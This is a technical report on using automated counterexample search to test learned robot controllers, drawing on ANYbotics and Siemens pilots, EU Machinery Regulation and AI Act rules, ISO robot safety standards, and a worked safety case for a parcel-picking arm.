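A successful search produces more failures than people want to review one by one. In the pilot, algorithm A failed about 256 of its 429 tests. At five minutes each, reviewing these failures would take a person 21 hours, and many would involve the same narrow gap in a slightly different place. ANYbotics made this manageable by automatically sorting the outcomes into types and drawing each run as a path as wide as the robot, with the smallest distance marked. The engineers rated these pictures highly, and the team used them to recognise common patterns. The pictures helped less with comparing two algorithms, and engineers asked for a tool that shows two runs side by side.

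A robot manufacturer is more likely to recover the staff costs of a search than a factory that buys one robot for one task, unless the factory plans to install many copies. ANYbotics can use the same tests for every version of its navigation software, and each correction can benefit many robots at many sites. The Siemens team, by contrast, had two weeks to get one workstation working.

Development habits in robotics can make adoption harder. Chur and colleagues write that robot developers often lack formal software engineering practices and that systems for automatically building, testing and releasing each change are uncommon. Without such a system, somebody has to start every retest by hand. The review also found no robotics papers on boundary value analysis, an old and simple technique that tests values just inside and just outside a limit. For algorithm A, this would mean trying gaps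 slightly wider and slightly narrower than the robot should accept. A company could do that with a few handmade scenes before considering a search.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

ANYbotics wrote the software it tests, and Siemens fine-tuned π0.5 on its own computers. Many robot buyers will have less access to the software that controls their robots. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) offered its robot-control models only to early-access partners, though its separate reasoning model for robots was more widely available.

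Surrealist does not need access to the navigation software's internals. It sends a scene description and receives a recording of the run, so a supplier could in principle allow such tests without revealing its code or the model's weights. The Federal Aviation Administration did something similar when it gave researchers a compiled version of ACAS X. The customer still needs a copy that runs in a simulator and permission to run it thousands of times.

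Updates add to the problem because a new model may fail where the old one succeeded, so a customer who switches has to repeat the tests. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced Google DeepMind's next robot-control model on 10 November, little more than three months after the July release. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the customer may not know that the old results no longer apply. A purchase contract could require the supplier to give notice of each update and provide a test copy before the robots switch to it.

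Customers also can't learn much from one another. ANYbotics publishes detailed results for two experimental algorithms but not for the software it sells, and Siemens describes its failures but not how often the robot succeeded. Both have understandable commercial reasons, but another company can't calculate how many failures a search would find for a given cost, which is probably what it would most want to know before paying for one. ANYbotics could reveal some of this without giving away its test scenes, for instance by publishing how many distinct faults engineers first saw in Surrealist and how many they first saw in the field.

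### A success rate of 96% on a car production line

Even a much higher success rate than the one in Erlangen can be too low for production. 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a trial of the November model with the carmaker Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik. Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 worked on production lines in Hungary and Germany, where it took metal brackets out of bulk containers and sorted them in the order the line needed them. It succeeded 96% of the time. 宋's *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (2026) quotes Apptronik's chief executive as saying that performance had dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line.

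This was a proof of concept, and the companies didn't disclose the number of attempts, the time per task or the speed of the line. The number of attempts affects how precisely we can estimate the success rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 out of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%.

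If the rate really is 96% per bracket, a robot that handles 1,000 brackets a day fails 40 times a day. At three minutes per failure, a worker would need two hours a day to correct them, assuming someone notices them. A misplaced bracket may go unnoticed until a worker further down the line reaches for it. If parts come in sets of ten brackets and the failures are independent, only about two thirds of the sets are completely right.

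At this failure rate, failures are still easy to find, since 74 ordinary attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Sorting them by cause, as Siemens did, is probably the best use of a tester's time. Proving that a later version fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, by the 3/n bound. At one minute each, those attempts would take 50 hours on the line, and testers would have to repeat them after the next update to the model.

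## What safety certification asks for and what search can supply

Safety law is concerned with injuries, not production errors. A robot that misplaces 40 brackets a day can still be legal if a fence keeps people away from it. But if a robot's failures can crush a hand, it can be illegal to sell even when those failures are rare.

The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess a machine's risks, meet a list of health and safety requirements, document how they did so and attach the CE mark. They do all of this themselves for most machines.

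### Which learned functions need outside assessment

Some categories of product need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to do this work. Two of these categories concern machine learning. One is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions and are sold separately. The other is systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. For these built-in systems, the notified body assesses only the learned safety system.

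A safety function supports a protective measure, and its failure could increase a risk. A network that detects people and stops a robot arm therefore has a safety function. A network that decides how to grip a box normally doesn't, even if it controls every movement of the arm.

| Learned part | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Picking controller behind a conventional fence or scanner | The manufacturer |
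| Person detector that keeps learning in use | A notified body |
| Person detector with fixed weights, sold as a separate device | Probably a notified body, for the reasons below |
| Balance controller of a walking robot | Depends on whether balance counts as a safety function |

The third row is difficult because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, warns that the term may cover more than many technologists assume. Most neural networks in robots are trained before sale and don't change afterwards, so on a narrow reading they aren't self-evolving.

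The preamble to the signed text of the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) supports both readings. It exempts software that is incapable of learning or evolving and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A fixed network meets the first condition but arguably not the second, since nobody programmed its behaviour. The preamble also gives the systems' dependence on data and their opacity as reasons for outside assessment, and a fixed network has both properties.

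The dispute may matter little for a separately sold person detector, because one with a fixed network would probably need outside assessment under either reading. Devices that detect people are in another category, where a manufacturer can assess its own product only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise a notified body must assess it, as the Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirmed in its draft minutes. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under the Regulation.

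The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) include a sheet on the two machine-learning categories. The consultancy IBF Solutions reported that the Commission planned to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026.

### What the manufacturer must document

The risk assessment covers the intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is misuse that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. If warehouse staff are likely to put a 3 kg parcel in a bin meant for 2 kg parcels, the manufacturer has to consider how the robot will handle it. The limits of a search space therefore matter legally. According to the preamble to the European Union's rules, a machine fails the requirements only under conditions that could result from lawful and readily predictable behaviour, so a counterexample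 outside those conditions doesn't make it non-compliant.

The technical file must contain the risk assessment, the protective measures, any remaining risks and the results of tests. For an autonomous machine whose safety-related operations depend on sensor data, the European Union also requires, where appropriate, a description of the system's capabilities and limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. A search report fits in the part of this description that covers testing. The manufacturer must keep the file for at least ten years.

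Authorities can also demand the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as text that humans can understand, and a list of network weights doesn't fit that definition. The safety case for a learned function will therefore probably have to depend more on test results than the case for ordinary software.

A log of which safety software the machine has run must remain available for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, a log of data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. The wording restricts both logs to proving compliance to an authority, so a company that wants to turn field incidents into new test scenes should probably record those incidents separately.

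### The AI Act after July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of most of the AI Act on 27 July 2026. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including the classification rule and a provision on testing in real conditions. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the German occupational safety and standardisation body KAN, the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time.

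The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can follow those made for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that it meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

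The AI Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set beforehand. The Commission has to reflect this rule for machinery, which could change how companies report tests. If the machinery version keeps the rule, a manufacturer will need to estimate how often its robot fails in use, and the share of tests that fail in a guided search would not be enough.

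The European Union also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. An AI system that only automates a task or improves performance no longer counts as having a safety function, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A picking controller could qualify if nothing else prevents the arm from hitting someone. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to put independent safeguards around a learned controller.

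### How certified safeguards contain an uncertified controller

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. Part 2 now contains the force and pressure limits for contact between robots and people, which used to be in a separate document.

In a typical cell, the learned controller sends movement commands to the arm, and a separate safety controller measures the arm's speed and position. If the arm exceeds its speed limit, or a scanner detects a person too close, the safety controller stops the arm, and the network can't override it. The safety argument therefore holds for any sequence of commands the network might send, including those no search would find.

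The distance at which the scanner must detect a person can be calculated from figures that do not depend on what the network has learned. Suppose the arm moves at up to 1 m/s, the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed safety standards commonly assume, covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.10 m before it starts braking and about 0.15 m while braking. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 0.89 m away, plus allowances for measurement error and for reaching past the detection zone.

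The safety controller itself must be extremely reliable. ISO 13849-1, a functional-safety standard, grades safety functions from a to e. Robots commonly need level d for important safety functions, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n bound, showing this through testing alone would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years on one machine.

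Engineers calculate the hardware's failure rate from the known failure rates of its components and the way its circuits check each other. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards control its faults through the development process, with written specifications, reviews and tests of each part. This works for a few hundred lines of code that compare a speed with a limit, but poorly for a network with millions of weights, because an engineer can't trace each weight to a requirement.

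Certified safeguards don't cover every hazard. Force limits for contact are set for objects of a certain shape, but a robot with a learned controller might pick up something sharp. The European Union also requires that no piece held by a machine fall or be ejected, but a fence or scanner may not stop a flying parcel. Self-evolving machines must stay within their "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the limits on movement, but no simple sensor can detect that a robot is doing the wrong task. Search is most useful for hazards like these, where the controller's learned behavior still affects the risk.

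### AI inside the safety function

Sometimes a conventional sensor isn't enough, for instance when a machine has to distinguish a person from a pallet. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes how to think about AI in safety functions. It first classifies systems by the role of the AI. The classes range from AI that makes decisions within the safety function to AI that has no influence on safety because it is kept separate and its behaviour is constrained, as in the cell above.

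The report then sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional-safety standards are sufficient for the first class. For the second, they are sufficient only when combined with additional methods. For the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small network with a few well-understood inputs might be in the second class, while a large vision-language-action model that decides when to stop for people would probably be in the third.

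TR 5469 gives guidance but sets no binding requirements. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has three parts that cover requirements, guidance and examples. Counterexample search could be one of the additional methods for the second class, alongside checks on the training data and monitoring during operation.

### Robots that have to balance

A robot arm is usually safe once its brakes are on, but a humanoid that loses power falls over and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. The European Union requires an emergency stop to work "without creating additional risks", and allows it to trigger protective movements where necessary. A four-legged robot could lie down. A humanoid might have to step back and kneel, which requires its balance controller to keep working during the emergency.

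In that case, the balance controller is arguably part of the safety function. If it is learned and counts as self-evolving, a notified body would have to assess it. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

A manufacturer can reduce the risk of a humanoid falling on someone by keeping people beyond the distance it can fall, but this removes much of the reason to buy a humanoid. If people will work closer than that, the manufacturer needs evidence about falls. Learned adversaries like those that toppled ANYmal could help provide it, especially if the search also triggers the emergency stop at the worst moment in the robot's stride.

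### The position in the United States

US federal law has no counterpart to CE marking for industrial machinery. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) holds employers responsible for machine safety through its rules on machine guarding and a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards. The US robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but it can be used as evidence of what a careful employer should have done.

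A search report would matter mainly in purchase contracts, insurance and lawsuits. It could also hurt the company that commissioned it, because an unfixed counterexample shows that the company knew about the hazard.

### A safety case for a learned picking arm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In an invented example, an arm with a suction gripper lifts parcels from a bin and swings them to a conveyor. A fixed network chooses the grip and the movement. A certified speed limit of 2 m/s applies to the outer edge of the parcel, and a scanner stops the arm when somebody on a nearby walkway comes too close.

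The safeguards prevent the arm from hitting anyone, but the stop creates another hazard. Braking a 3 kg parcel from 2 m/s in 0.3 seconds adds a sideways force of about 20 newtons, which could tear the parcel off the suction cup just as a person approaches. If the parcel comes loose at height h with speed v, the furthest it can fly is

R = (v/g) · √(v² + 2gh), where g = 9.81 m/s².

A parcel that slips from the gripper at 2 m/s and a height of 1.2 m can travel up to 1.07 m horizontally before it lands. The walkway begins 0.80 m beyond the furthest point that a carried parcel reaches, so a dropped parcel could land on it. The calculation does not show whether the network ever grips a parcel badly enough for this to happen.

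| Step | What the team does | What search contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Identifies a flying parcel as a danger to people on the walkway | Nothing; someone has to think of it |
| Requirement | Parcels must stay at least 10 cm short of the walkway | Nothing |
| Search space | Varies weight up to 3 kg, surface, position in the bin and moment of the stop | Nothing; the limits come from site data and foreseeable misuse |
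| Method and budget | Runs 2,000 random tests and 2,000 with each of two guided methods, about 25 hours at 15 seconds each | The evidence itself |
| Failures found | Random tests find none and guided ones find 23, of which 19 recur in at least eight of ten repeats | Concrete cases; engineers find the cause |
| Repair | Lowers the speed limit to 1 m/s near the walkway, adds a low panel and retrains the network to grip closer to the centre | Shows what to fix and supplies training scenes |
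| Renewed search | Runs another 6,000 tests on the changed cell and finds no failures | Evidence, but no proof that none remain |
| Hardware tests | Repeats the 19 failures and 40 randomly chosen passes on the old and new versions, with nobody nearby | Chooses some of the cases; can't replace the trials |
| Monitoring | Records dropped parcels, weights and stops | Suggests what to watch for; can't detect new conditions |

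The lower speed limit is the most important repair. At 1 m/s a parcel can fly at most 0.51 m, which leaves it 0.29 m short of the walkway, and the panel catches parcels that bounce or slide. This part of the safety argument therefore no longer depends on the network. With retraining alone, the company would still have had to defend the claim that the network never grips a heavy parcel badly. The speed limit and panel also follow the order in the Machinery Regulation, which puts safer design first, then protective measures, and warnings last.

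The 2,000 random tests without a failure would have supported an upper limit of about 0.15% on the failure rate, and only if parcels on site varied as they did in the simulation. At 5,000 parcels a day, even that limit would allow seven or eight ejected parcels a day, so the guided search was worth its 17 hours of computing.

The steps before the search are the weakest. If nobody had thought of the sudden stop, the search would never have varied its timing, and the file would have contained 6,000 tests and no failures.

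### The case for search as safety evidence

Search results are repeatable if the simulator is deterministic and the software versions and random seeds stay the same. A notified body can then rerun a counterexample and get the same result, but it can't rerun the week of observation behind an experienced engineer's report. Search also covers combinations, such as an overweight parcel, a poor grip and a sudden stop, that a tester might only check separately.

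Before the Omnibus was adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised that risk assessments must be based on current technical standards until harmonised standards appear, and that manufacturers must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. If counterexample searches become routine, a manufacturer that runs only ordinary trials could find it harder to defend its risk assessment after an accident.

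### How much searching is enough

The Machinery Regulation, ISO 10218 and TR 5469 don't specify how many tests to run. A supplier can run a weak search for an hour, find nothing and describe the robot as tested by AI. Requiring a minimum number of runs wouldn't solve this, since 10,000 runs over a narrow range can be less informative than 500 over a realistic one.

One way to judge a search is to plant known faults in the controller, such as a delayed grip or a wrong weight estimate, and count how many it finds. Finding all ten out of ten supports a detection rate above about 74% with 95% confidence, but only for faults similar to the planted ones. The supplier should also report how many of the planted faults random testing finds, and should fix the search budget in advance so that it can't stop testing when the results look good.

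### When a simulator is good enough for certification

No simulator is accurate for everything, so a general claim that one is "validated" has little value. The parcel search needs accurate stopping times, suction forces and flight distances, while box colour matters only if it affects the network's grip. The team should measure these quantities on the real arm, particularly at the extremes of the search space, where a guided search spends much of its time and the simulator is often least accurate.

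The measured error can then become part of the requirement. Suppose the real parcels land up to 8 cm further than the simulated ones. A simulated run that meets the requirement by only 5 cm should count as unresolved, and the team should repeat it on hardware or treat it as a failure. This doesn't help with effects that the simulator leaves out, such as a suction cup that wears out after six months.

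### Whether an update voids the evidence

Test results apply only to the version tested, as critics point out, but a team can repeat the simulated part of the parcel case in about a day, and ANYbotics engineers already rerun old scenes on new releases. The speed limit, the panel and the flight-distance calculation remain valid after any update that does not change them. Hardware trials cost more to repeat, so the team could begin with the cases where the old and new networks behave most differently.

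The law is less strict about updates than this criticism suggests. European Union law defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must assess the machine again. A planned software update normally falls outside the definition, but under the law's preamble, the original risk assessment should cover it.

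The rules are stricter for a learned safety function with a type-examination certificate, which a notified body issues after examining the design and a sample machine. The manufacturer must report every change that may affect compliance, and the notified body must approve it. Certificates last at most five years. A supplier that releases a new model every three months would release about 20 in that time, and each could need approval, which is another reason to keep fast-changing models out of safety functions.

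A company that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as the cell's manufacturer. If it fine-tunes a purchased model for the cell, it therefore can't assume that the supplier's tests cover the fine-tuned model.

### Who decides whether search evidence counts

The clearest precedent for using search in safety certification is ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. Search only supplemented millions of ordinary simulations there, so ACAS X isn't a precedent for approving a system on search results alone.

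For a picking arm with conventional safeguards, the manufacturer decides what evidence to put in its file, and an authority might not examine it until there is a complaint or an accident. For a learned safety function, the notified body has considerable freedom. If the manufacturer hasn't used harmonised standards, the body must carry out appropriate tests to check that the manufacturer's solution meets the requirements. When it verifies a single machine and no standard exists, it decides which tests are appropriate. It could therefore accept a search report as supporting evidence, run its own search or insist on physical tests.

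More standards will reduce this freedom only gradually. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a summary by the European construction-equipment association CECE, reports that the Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of existing machinery standards. Most of these were not written with learned controllers in mind. A manufacturer that plans to rely on search should therefore agree on the search space, the budget and the simulator checks with its notified body before running the tests. Otherwise it may have to repeat months of work because the body wants a different range of weights.
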